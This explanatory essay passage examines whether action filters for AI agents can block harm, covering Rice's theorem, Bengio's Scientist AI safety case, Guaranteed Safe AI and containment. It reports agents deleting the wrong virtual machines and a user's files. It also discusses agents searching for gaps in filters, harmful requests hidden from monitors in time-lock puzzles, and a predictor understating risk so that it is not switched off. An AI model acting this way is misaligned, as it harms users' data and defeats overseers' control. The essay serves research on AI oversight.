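In a comment on the Arbital page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that a system built to maximise something, with a list of exceptions, looked doomed, but he doubted that sensible people would build one. Today's language-model agents partly support his doubt, since nobody gives them a formula to maximise. However, the OpenAI model that deleted three virtual machines when it could not find three others had no such formula, and it still replaced a failed plan with a similar one. Premise 4 therefore doesn't require an agent that maximises anything, although it is most convincing for one that does.

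*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives a further reason to expect overlooked routes. An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. A novice cannot foresee a strong chess program's moves, whereas anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so even a perfect opponent has no surprises in that game. An agent is usually uncontainable because it is more skilled than the people trying to predict it. Someone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, could play at least as well by making those moves.

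Unpredictable moves are less of a problem for a filter than for a chess player, because the filter only has to judge the action the agent submits, not predict it. Judging fails in what Yudkowsky calls strong uncontainability, where the agent uses facts its overseers don't know. People in the eleventh century could have understood cooling a house with river water, but a sketch of an air conditioner would not have shown them that it would work. A filter in their position can inspect the whole plan and still not predict its effects. It can refuse any plan it doesn't understand, but then it also blocks useful ones like the air conditioner.

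### What Rice's theorem rules out

The option to refuse also matters for a mathematical objection to filters. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack: no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it has that property.

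Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied this reasoning to harm in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. For any program T that cannot itself affect the outside world, one can write a new program that runs T and then performs a harmful operation. The new program does harm if and only if T stops. A checker that could always tell whether a program does harm could therefore always tell whether T stops, which Turing proved impossible.

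*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still unresolved when Pérez-Acle wrote. Running such programs for long enough will identify each one that opens the safe, but no procedure can identify every one that never will.

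Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that total containment of a superintelligent machine is impossible, though they accepted that a checker might have an arbitrarily small error rate. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, objects that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers work with particular programs and can write them so that their behaviour is easy to check. Fox's *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) also disputes that Rice's theorem can settle in general whether machines have traits such as being contained or moral.

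CSER's point is of limited help to a filter, because an agent with a command line can write programs that no engineer chose, including the one about Goldbach's conjecture. It helps more if the filter is allowed to refuse. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a language model that can produce any text. They prove that a filter can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. If no such algorithm exists, a filter can still block every forbidden text, but it will also block infinitely many permitted ones.

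Pérez-Acle describes the room this leaves. Let P be the set of safe programs, O the programs that the filter is obliged to let through, and A the programs it does let through. The filter does its job if

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

A reliable filter passes every program it is required to pass and no unsafe ones. Rice's theorem makes this impossible if the filter has to pass every safe program. If it only has to pass safe, short scripts without loops, for example, it can check for those and refuse the rest. The Linux operating system already uses a filter like this for programs that extend its core, and admits only those the filter can prove safe.

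Filtering this cautiously also blocks safe work. In simulations of very small systems, Pérez-Acle tried a crude rule that refused any system containing the forbidden operation, even if the system could never reach that operation. The rule passed 71.9% of the safe systems with three states, but only 47.3% of the safe systems with five.

Programs that fool a checker are rare unless someone writes them for that purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and ran each for a limited number of steps. A limit of eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but limits of 128 steps or more missed none. He also wrote programs that called a checker on themselves and then did the opposite of its verdict. Each fooled its checker unless the checker ran the program for the entire time allowed. Rice's theorem therefore matters for filters mainly if the agent is writing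 programs to fool them, as in premise 4.

A filter can also watch what a script does instead of predicting it from the text. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on listed actions if it observes every action of the running program and can stop each one. Because such a monitor intercepts each action before it takes effect, it doesn't need to predict the action. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that no runtime monitor can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will break a policy, which is correct about predicting the action but doesn't rule out this kind of enforcement.

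A filter can enforce a rule about actions by intercepting them. Enforcing a rule about outcomes also depends on facts such as whether a backup exists, which Rice's theorem does not address. The proofs assume that a given operation is harmful, and Pérez-Acle says explicitly that this is not a model of harm. They therefore do not support premises 2 and 3, which concern knowledge of the world and a standard of harm.

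Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) make a similar division in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They accept that no procedure can verify the alignment of an arbitrary model. But if a model always stops, a designer can add a judge that checks each output and replaces any it rejects with an approved one. The combined system then always satisfies the judge. They write that the main remaining difficulty is defining the judge.

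### Trusting the predictor

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) argues that a filter should use less compute than the model it oversees, or there is little point in having both. But the paper proves that a much faster filter can miss harmful requests that the model can decode. The proof hides a harmful request inside a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a long computation to solve. A filter without time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the request from an innocent prompt. If developers instead make the filter as powerful as the model, they have to work out how to align the filter.

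More computing time doesn't always help, either. Ball and colleagues show that for every language model there is a second model, about equally fast, whose outputs are harmful under some definition of harm. No efficient filter can distinguish these outputs from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the models do. Refusing doubtful cases helps little, because the filter would also have to refuse the first model's outputs. Ball and colleagues conclude that an aligned system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement, which is close to the strongest conclusion the five premises could support.

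The theorems are weaker than that conclusion because they prove only that such models exist. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models they construct for the prompt-filter proofs behave in contrived ways. For the theorem about outputs, they also construct the definition of harm, so the theorem doesn't show that filtering fails under a definition fixed beforehand, such as the loss of files that have no backup.

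Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that the need for trusted supervisors never ends. A supervisor weaker than a general AI has blind spots, while one strong enough to audit it is itself a general AI and needs its own supervisor. But the proof assumes that every supervisor keeps modifying itself and that any guarantee must survive each modification. Developers can freeze a filter and test that version. They then have to establish whether that one system is trustworthy, which Rice's theorem doesn't rule out. That may still be hard, since a large model's reports can be wrong in ways that testers fail to notice.

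### Which parts of alignment a filter needs

Dividing alignment into four requirements helps show how much of it a filter would need if the argument is right. An aligned agent needs world knowledge to predict the results of its actions, and a standard of harm to identify the results that people would have reason to object to. It also needs honest reporting, so that what it tells people matches its conclusions, and good motivation, so that it acts well even when nobody is checking.

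A filter that enforces an outcome rule in an open environment needs world knowledge. Developers already have commercial reasons to build models with plenty of it, because agents are useless without it, and an AI can have it without being aligned. This requirement makes a filter expensive to build and run, but it doesn't by itself make the filter as hard to align as the agent.

A filter can use a narrower standard of harm than an aligned agent needs. An unrestricted agent has to choose among all possible outcomes, and may have to weigh the dog against the mother's burns. A filter only has to recognise outcomes bad enough to block, such as a client losing files, which doesn't require a complete morality. It can pass doubtful cases to a person. The narrow standard becomes less adequate the harder the agent searches, because more of the agent's proposals will fall outside the cases the filter's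 designers considered.

Honest reporting is trivial for a program that compares characters or for the water tank's shield, but it is harder to ensure in a learned predictor. Such a model could internally estimate that a deletion carries a 15% risk but output 0.1%, because of a flaw in its training or because the low number serves some goal. The filter would then allow the deletion. Researchers call the task of getting a model to report what it has computed internally "eliciting latent knowledge".

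The requirements for a filter and an agent differ most on motivation. An agent chooses its own steps over a long task, so its goals matter a great deal, whereas a filter answers one question about one action. The tank's shield has no goals and works well within its model. A learned filter must have no goals that would give it a reason to answer falsely, which may be difficult to verify. But this requires less than caring about people's interests, and it is largely the same as requiring the filter to report honestly.

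The premises therefore support the conclusion that filtering shares some parts of the alignment problem, but not that reliable filtering is as hard as alignment. A filter against harm in the open world needs a workable standard of harm and honest reports, and greater capability doesn't automatically provide either. As agents become better at searching, the filter needs a more complete standard and more of the agent's knowledge, so reliable filtering becomes closer to alignment in difficulty.

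### Which premise each reply denies

One reply is that an honest predictor without goals is enough. Supporters of this reply can accept the first four premises and agree that the predictor must be powerful. They deny the suggestion in premise 5 that trusting a powerful predictor is as hard as trusting a powerful agent, since a system without goals has no motive to deceive. Ball and colleagues object that if such a predictor is as intelligent as the agent, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent. Supporters could answer that a predictor only estimates what an action will do, and that people still want someone or something to carry out the work.

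Those who think filters should limit what an agent can reach reject premise 1, that a filter must foresee harm in order to block it. If the agent has no permission to change anything in `/srv/projects`, it cannot harm the firm's records by any route that needs this permission, including the move to `/tmp`. Arbital similarly advises confining AI systems to approved strategies instead of forbidding bad ones. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that whether an agent's action is harmful depends on how the authority it uses compares with the authority the user granted. It recommends least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires and enforcing the limit outside the model. Such a filter does not need to predict harm, but it does not prevent harm done within the granted authority.

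Those who hold that a learned filter only has to beat human review dispute that premise 4 describes present agents. If most harmful actions are mistakes, like the mishandled `$HOME` variable that caused Matt Shumer to lose his files, then agents usually aren't searching for gaps in the filter. They also argue that a filter that misses some harmful actions is still an improvement if the people who would otherwise approve each step would miss more. This comparison is less informative when an agent responds to each refusal with a similar proposal, because a filter that catches more ordinary mistakes than people do may still let through one of the repeated attempts.

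## The view that an honest predictor without goals is enough

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, is the main proponent of the argument that people could trust a powerful predictor because it has no goals. He founded the nonprofit LawZero to build one. His design, Scientist AI, is trained only to estimate how probable statements are. As a filter, it would estimate the probability that an action causes harm, and ordinary code would apply the threshold rule and block the action if necessary.

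Bengio traces the danger in current models to how developers train them. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a model trained to please people learns to "care" about the effects of its own answers. This can lead to flattery, and more generally to unintended goals. Training on human writing adds to the problem, because people pursue goals and sometimes deceive. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares his alternative to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

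A predictor can foresee the consequences of its answer without choosing the answer for those consequences. Suppose it predicts that an annoyed administrator will switch it off if it reports a 15% risk for deleting a folder. A system that had picked up the goal of staying in use might report 1%. Scientist AI should still report 15%, because its answers should depend only on its evidence and its starting assumptions. Such a filter could work without good motivation, but it would still need to meet the other three requirements for alignment. Bengio's keynote *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* makes the more modest claim that the system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. A filter can handle this by blocking the action whenever the predictor gives no answer, though that would also block some useful work.

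### Acting on hypotheses that may be wrong

An honest predictor can still be unsure which account of the world is right. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare it to a committee whose members hold different theories, all of which fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. Using the highest harm estimate is always safe, because that estimate is at least as high as the right member's, but it lets one member with an implausible theory block every action. They therefore look for rules that give weight to an alarming theory only if it is plausible.

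The predictor in the paper is a Bayesian oracle, an idealised system that updates its beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. Each hypothesis *h* is a complete account of how the oracle's observations arise. The oracle starts with a prior P(*h*), the plausibility of *h* before any data. After observations z₁ to z_t, which together make up the data D, its plausibility is

P(h | D) ∝ P(h) × P(z₁ | h) × … × P(z_t | h)

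where ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(z | *h*) is the probability that *h* gave to observation z. Hypotheses that predicted the data well gain plausibility, and the others lose it. Write *x* for the proposed action together with the state of the world, and P(harm | *x*, *h*, D) for the probability of harm according to *h*. The filter needs to know P(harm | *x*, *h*\*, D), where *h*\* is the true hypothesis. It cannot calculate this, because it does not know which hypothesis is true, but it can look for an upper bound.

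The simpler of the two main bounds applies if the observations are independent draws from a world that doesn't change. The filter multiplies each hypothesis's plausibility by its probability of harm and picks the hypothesis with the largest product, written h̃. After enough observations,

P(harm | x, h\*, D) ≤ P(harm | x, h̃, D)

so if the cautious hypothesis h̃ rates an action as safe enough, the action really is safe enough. The proof is short. With enough data, the true hypothesis becomes the most plausible one. Since h̃ has at least as large a product as *h*\* but is no more plausible, its probability of harm must be at least as large. However, the theorem doesn't give the number of observations that is "enough".

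An agent's observations are not independent, because each action affects what the agent sees next. For this case the filter ranks the hypotheses from most to least plausible. It keeps a hypothesis if its plausibility is at least a fraction α of the combined plausibility of itself and everything ranked above it. Let S be the set it keeps, and δ the chance of failure that the designer accepts. If α is smaller than δ × P(*h*\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

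P(harm | x, h\*, D) ≤ the largest P(harm | x, h, D) for any h in S

This works because the true hypothesis probably stays in the set. The probability that its plausibility ever drops below δ times its prior is at most δ. A weaker version of the bound skips the ranking and divides the largest product by δ × P(*h*\*), but the result can be far above 100%, and a filter can't use a bound that high.

### Three hypotheses about one folder

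Suppose an oracle on the office server considers three hypotheses about `/srv/projects/2019`. They started out equally plausible, and the data so far have moved them to these values:

| Hypothesis | Plausibility | Probability of harm from deletion | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backed up and unused | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| A billing program reads it | 8% | 60% | 4.8% |
| It synchronises with a client's computer | 2% | 95% | 1.9% |

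Suppose also that the harm would be nine times as bad as a wrongful block, which puts the threshold for blocking at 10%. Adding up the products, the ordinary way to combine the hypotheses, gives a risk of 6.8%, so the filter allows the deletion. Under the rule for independent data, the filter uses only the billing hypothesis, which has the largest product, and blocks the deletion because 60% is above the threshold.

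The decision under the ranking rule depends on α. With α at 10%, the billing hypothesis would need a plausibility of at least 9.8% to stay in the set, so only the harmless hypothesis remains and the filter allows the deletion. With α at 5%, the billing hypothesis stays and the filter uses its estimate of 60%. With α at 1%, the client hypothesis stays too, and the estimate rises to 95%.

A strong guarantee requires a very small α. Each hypothesis had a prior of one third, so with an α of 5%, the guarantee still allows a chance of just over 15% that the bound fails. To bring this down to 1%, α must be below 0.33%. If the oracle had started with a million equally plausible hypotheses, α would have to be below one in a hundred million, and almost any hypothesis with a little support could block the deletion. An oracle for the open world would have to consider far more than a million hypotheses.

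More data helps only if it bears on the right hypothesis. Suppose the filter checks last month's access log and finds that no program opened the folder, which was 95% likely under the harmless and client hypotheses but only 5% likely under the billing hypothesis. The billing hypothesis falls to about 0.5%, while the client hypothesis rises to 2.2% and now has the largest product. The rule for independent data therefore still blocks the deletion, with an estimate of 95%. It will keep blocking until both dangerous hypotheses have smaller products than the harmless one, which for the client hypothesis means a plausibility of about 0.1%. If nothing on the server can show whether a client's computer is involved, the filter may never allow the deletion.

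### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a gambling game small enough for a computer to do the Bayesian calculations exactly. In each episode the agent chooses among ten actions, each described by a random list of ten zeros and ones. An action's average reward is the number of positions where its list and a hidden list of the same length both have a one. Random noise moves each reward up or down. The filter treats each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists as a hypothesis.

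The agent learns about the hidden list from its rewards and tends to choose actions that it expects to yield high rewards. But if a single reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The limit is about equal to the average reward expected from the best action, so the actions with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 turns.

Over 10,000 episodes, the researchers compared the two cautious rules with a filter that averaged over the hypotheses and one that was given the true hidden list. At low thresholds, the filter with the true list prevented nearly all explosions, and the averaging filter prevented all of them. At a 10% threshold, the machine exploded often even with the filter that had the true list. If every action carried a 10% risk, an explosion within 25 turns would be about 93% likely.

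With α close to zero, the ranking rule blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to one, the rule blocked little and the agent often died. At values in between, the rule performed much like plain averaging, sometimes a bit better or worse. The rule for independent data was about as strict as the ranking rule with a low α, although the game violates that rule's assumptions. So in this game the cautious rules offered a guarantee, but didn't clearly balance safety and reward better than averaging did.

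The researchers also found that the ranking rule's estimate was at least as high as the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees. But most of the overestimates were for less dangerous actions, so for actions with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually made the estimate too low.

### What the bounds take for granted

Both bounds require the true hypothesis to be among those the oracle considers and to have a prior above zero. If the folder is under a legal hold and none of the three hypotheses includes one, the hold will not affect any rule's decision. More data will only make the oracle more confident in one of those three hypotheses.

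The bounds also assume that harm is already defined as an event that either happens or doesn't, and that some process supplies data about it. One hypothesis might be about when files are lost, and another about when somebody reports lost files. As long as people report every loss, the data fit both equally well. If a loss goes unreported, the data favour the second, although the filter needs the first. Bengio and colleagues point out that with a small enough α, both hypotheses stay in the set until the reporting first fails. The filter could then block the first action that interferes with the reports, provided that interference counts as harm under the true hypothesis.

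Exact calculation is possible for 1,024 hypotheses, but not for every plausible account of how offices, clients and courts behave. The researchers hope to train neural networks to approximate the calculation. Their list of unsolved problems includes correcting for the networks' mistakes and making sure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimates.

Matt MacDermott, a co-author of the paper, raised the most obvious objection when he shared Bengio's blog post *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024) on two AI safety forums. He expected most readers to think that obtaining the oracle was the hard part, and that it would take further advances, such as a way to elicit a model's latent knowledge. He answered, "yes, I think so", and added that Bengio would probably agree. MacDermott described the goal as a safety case that involves proofs,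 which is weaker than a formal proof of safety.

### LawZero's safety case

LawZero published a case for this view in July 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out how developers might train an approximate oracle and why it would be unlikely to deceive them.

The first step is to rewrite the training data so that claims are separate from facts. If someone in IT emails that everything under `/srv` has a backup, the data record only that this person wrote this on that date. The predictor must assign a probability to the backup's existence. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. During training, the predictor has to evaluate the truth of each claim as a possible explanation of why someone made it. A filter can then get the probability that the folder has a backup, not just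 a prediction of what a person would say about it.

The training target is the Bayesian answer given a fixed set of data. The consequences of the predictor's answers may not influence which version of the predictor the developers keep. For example, if a version's low risk estimate leads to the loss of a folder, they may not discard that version for causing the loss. They may only record the loss as ordinary evidence in the data for a later training run. The paper calls this property consequence-invariance. Formally, swapping future events that were equally probable beforehand must not change how training works.

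In one of the paper's examples, a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step, and the predictor's published forecast shifts the odds. Many different forecasts would come true if published, so a predictor with a hidden goal could choose the ones that steer the number to +5. A consequence-invariant predictor could not do this, because the symmetry would require any pull towards +5 to come with an equal pull towards −5. The paper acknowledges that such a predictor could still steer towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The paper requires the symmetry only of the training process, because a half-trained predictor makes lopsided errors.

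After training, a guardrail decides which of the predictor's answers to release. The same rule could decide which of an agent's actions to allow. It compares the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, with and without the action:

excess = log-odds(harm if the action goes ahead) − log-odds(harm if it does not)

The guardrail blocks the action if the excess reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 1, it would block an action that raises the risk from 1% to 3% (an excess of 1.1) but allow one that raises it from 30% to 33% (an excess of 0.14). The rule assumes that doing nothing is safe. Bengio and colleagues say that filters for agents would need some other conservative fallback when inaction isn't safe, for example when a disk is about to fill up.

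The central theorem concerns the danger that training produces a predictor that undermines its own guardrail. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set limit. Imagine sorting all possible predictors into groups according to how far their answers are from the honest target. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Then at every stage of training,

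P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each group, and training multiplies the share by at most a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Suppose the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users would require it to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of them. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper presents this number only as an illustration, since real mistakes need not be independent. C should be small because training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world, and so does not directly favour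 dangerous predictors. Nobody can calculate C or R yet. Finding many dangerous predictors in one group would refute the claim that R is small, but failing to find them would not prove it.

The chatbot example is also very different from an action filter's usual work. An agent can delete a folder with one approved action, so the filter has to make only one mistake, and on the same assumption one predictor in a hundred would make it. The safety case explicitly leaves out honest, uncoordinated mistakes and deliberate attacks on the predictor. But an agent that searches for gaps can get past an honest filter by finding an action whose risk the filter underestimates. The safety case therefore answers the worry that the filter might have goals of its own, which was part of premise 5 in the argument against filters, but not premise 4, that a searching agent will find what the filter overlooks.

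When an agent works for a long time, many steps that each pass the guardrail could add up to a large risk, so the designers have to assume or check that the whole sequence stays within the limit. They must also define what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition robust enough to withstand optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem", but they think the guardrail can work with a less perfect one.

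LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents Scientist AI as the ideal way to monitor the most capable AI systems and block their harmful actions. But the safety case describes a design, and there is no trained system to test. It states what rewriting the data must achieve but does not give a finished method for doing it. The predictor is also not supposed to start from an existing language model, so LawZero would have to build the world knowledge that commercial models already have. Bengio and colleagues suggest retraining an existing model this way as an experiment, which could at least show whether the method makes a model more honest.

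### World model, specification and verifier

Scientist AI is one of a family of proposals called Guaranteed Safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Bengio co-wrote, defines these proposals by three components: a world model, a specification and a verifier. The verifier uses the world model to check whether the AI meets the specification, and produces a guarantee that others can audit. The shield for the water tank is a small example. Its world model is the limits on the flow, and its specification includes a ban on overflowing.

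The guarantee can be a proof that something never happens, a proof that its probability stays below some limit, or an estimate that provably approaches such a limit as the computer gets more time. But the definition requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and it is better for the model to include too many possibilities than too few.

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees because they doubt that testing is enough. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Once people get used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them. An AI could also detect that it is being tested and behave well only then. They compare AI safety today to early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the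 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

The paper's example of a specification is a rule that an AI must never take an action that may plausibly cause harm to a person. Stating this rule mathematically requires formal definitions of harm and causation, which the authors accept are not easy to give in general. When no single specification is adequate, they suggest using several at once or a probability distribution over them.

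### Whether the difficulty has only moved

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that this scheme has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because its supporters still have to convince people that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong and why. He maintains a popular program for testing software and does not oppose formal proofs in general. His main example of overreach is a proposal to make DNA synthesis machines prove that each sequence they produce is safe for people. Biologists don't yet know what much of human genetic material does, so nobody could write the world model this proof would need.

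He also doubts that a predictor will remain only a predictor. Someone can turn it into an agent with a simple loop that asks it which action would be best, carries out the answer and asks again. Bengio and colleagues likewise say that their guarantees do not stop anyone from using the predictor as part of an agent. This is not a serious problem for the filter itself, since the filter's operator controls the code that calls the predictor. But an organisation that has built a predictor good enough to filter powerful agents also has most of what it needs to build such an agent.

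*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original paper, quotes and answers similar objections by Andrew Dickson. Dickson argues that a proof can cover only a simplified model of the world, and that even a good model needs detailed data about the starting conditions. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had proved that its software would run as designed, but they had no proof that it would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the software. He expects AI to help with writing proofs, but thinks the greatest difficulties come earlier, in building the model and the specification.

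Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model. She replies that the model has to be sound, which is easier than being exact. By sound she means conservative in the same sense as the water tank's model. A sound model can show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. She argues that scientists could show that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a human body. They could compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and check whether any pair would let the virus in. This test would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

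For an agent that clears disk space, a sound model is easy to write but not very useful. It would have to allow that any folder might synchronise with a client's computer or be under a legal hold, unless something rules this out. A filter based on this model would let no harmful deletion through, but it would also block nearly all the harmless ones. Making it less strict requires facts about the firm and its clients, which Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson doubt anyone can supply in full. Ammann's reply therefore shows that guarantees don't require a perfect model, but it leaves open whether a sound model can permit enough useful work.

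Her second safeguard is a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a safer mode if they differ. This suits systems that drift away from the model gradually, but the switch comes too late if the first sign of an error is that a client's files have disappeared.

She has a better answer for cases in which mistakes are reversible. A verifier can prove that a simpler backup controller could still return the system to safety after a step, instead of proving that the step is safe in every respect. This requires checking only a couple of steps ahead. On the office server, the filter would allow a deletion only if the system keeps a copy that it can restore. The filter would then need much less information about who uses the folder, but it would still need information about anything a restored copy cannot fix, such as an invoice run that failed in the meantime.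 There is no comparable backup for an email that someone has already read.

Ammann also concedes that she does not expect the approach to produce safe chatbots, because language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety. She thinks it best suits domains that science understands well and in which individual people's choices matter little, such as electrical grids and supply chains. An agent with an email account and a command line works in a setting more like a chatbot's than a power grid's.

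### What machine-checked proofs can cover

Formal proofs have had more success with software than with the physical world. Ammann cites seL4, a small operating-system core that engineers have fully verified. Verification has so far taken too much labour to spread widely, but she expects AI to change that. When she wrote, language models' success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark for automated theorem proving, had risen from 26% to 63% within a year. She thinks automated verification could end the race between those who fix bugs and those who exploit them.

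Suppose engineers prove that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Ordinary testing could not establish this, because there are too many possible inputs to try. The proof can cover them all because the rules that determine what the program does are written down in full. Its limits are also clear, since it doesn't cover larger inputs or hardware faults.

For an action filter, this kind of proof is most useful for checking the filter's own code. Engineers might prove, for example, that no sequence of tool calls can get past the filter, or that a program with access only to `/tmp` cannot delete anything elsewhere. But a proof that the delete command works correctly does not show that deleting `/srv/projects/2019` is harmless, because a correct command can still be run on the wrong folder. Even if AI makes proofs about software as easy to produce as Ammann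 hopes, the work that Dickson considers hardest, on the model and the specification, would remain.

The largest attempt to build a general filter of this kind is Safeguarded AI, a programme funded by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and formerly directed by Dalrymple. ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a nonprofit to develop the machine-learning part of a general-purpose system, but its *Safeguarded AI* funding page now lists that plan as cancelled. ARIA explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved so quickly that it made more sense to expand the programme's mathematical tools than to train specialised systems to use them.

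The new *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* confirms that the £18 million has gone to those tools. It also gives a political reason for the change. ARIA now thinks countries are less likely to agree in time to put powerful AI behind a gatekeeper, a component that checks an AI's outputs before they take effect. The programme is moving towards practical applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics, where engineers designed most of what the programme would have to model.

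## The view that filters should limit what an agent can reach

Computer-security engineers have long had to run programs whose behaviour they could not predict. They usually limit what such a program can reach, so that even its worst action does little damage. For AI agents this is called containment. A filter used for containment enforces a boundary and doesn't estimate what each action will cause. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better training lowers the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as people give agents more access. Anthropic therefore distinguishes between supervising what an agent does, for example by having a person approve each step, and supervising what it can do.

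### Rules that a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and stops the program before a forbidden one. Firewalls and most protections in operating systems work this way. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

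1. Whether a run breaks the rule depends on that run alone, and not on what could have happened in other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can make the run acceptable.
3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Shields need the last two conditions as well, and the water tank's rule against overflowing meets all three. So does Schneider's own example, that a program must not send anything after it has read a file. In the notation used for the tank, with ¬ for "not", this is

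G(read → G ¬send)

The monitor for this rule needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It allows everything in the first state. When the program reads a file, the monitor switches to the second state and blocks any later attempt to send a message. It needs no information about what the file contains, who the message is for or why the program is sending it.

Other common requirements fail the test. Once a seller has taken a customer's money, a monitor can block every action except delivering the goods, but it cannot make the seller deliver them. A ban on leaking a secret fails the first condition. A message leaks a secret if it would have been different had the secret been different, and the monitor can check only the message the program actually sends. To prevent leaks, the monitor has to enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on all sending, which also blocks harmless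 messages.

"Cause no harm" is not enforceable in this way either. A monitor that sees only an agent's steps can't distinguish a harmless deletion from one that breaks a billing program, so it must allow both or block both. Monitoring the billing program as well wouldn't help, because once it fails, stopping the agent is too late to prevent the harm. Schneider gives a similar example, a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds. A monitor can't enforce that rule because time keeps passing even if it stops a program. As with leaks, the monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as a ban on deleting anything outside `/tmp`. Containment is largely a matter of choosing stricter rules that block as little useful work as possible.

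Even an enforceable rule protects only against the events that its designer has identified. Schneider points out that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and that the monitor's definition of "send" must cover them all. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) shows how easy it is to miss one. The experiment replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to find out when different filters would have asked a person for approval. In 29 of the runs, an attack had succeeded through an identifiable action. A filter that asked before every action that changes something would have caught 18 of these. A second filter, which also asked before the agent fetched a web page if it had already read data, would have caught all 29. Fetching a page looks like reading, but the request can carry data to whoever runs the site. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the second filter would have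 made only nine more approval requests than the first, 1,904 instead of 1,895.

### Least privilege and sandboxes

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. It depends on complete mediation, the rule that every request must pass through an access check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that people can break either rule. An administrator may write a policy that is too permissive, or a developer's bug may let a request skip the check.

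The OpenAI model could not have damaged the wrong virtual machines if it had only had access to the three the user named. Matt Shumer would have kept his files if the agent had only been able to write to one project folder.

A sandbox enforces such limits by running the agent in an environment where the operating system refuses access to anything outside. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and they paid less attention to each one as the requests piled up. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent can read files and write inside the project folder, but cannot use the network unless someone allows it. The number of permission prompts fell by 84%. That figure measures interruptions and not harm, but it shows how many decisions people no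 longer have to make once a boundary limits the damage. (Anthropic has since also automated many approvals with a learned filter, called auto mode.)

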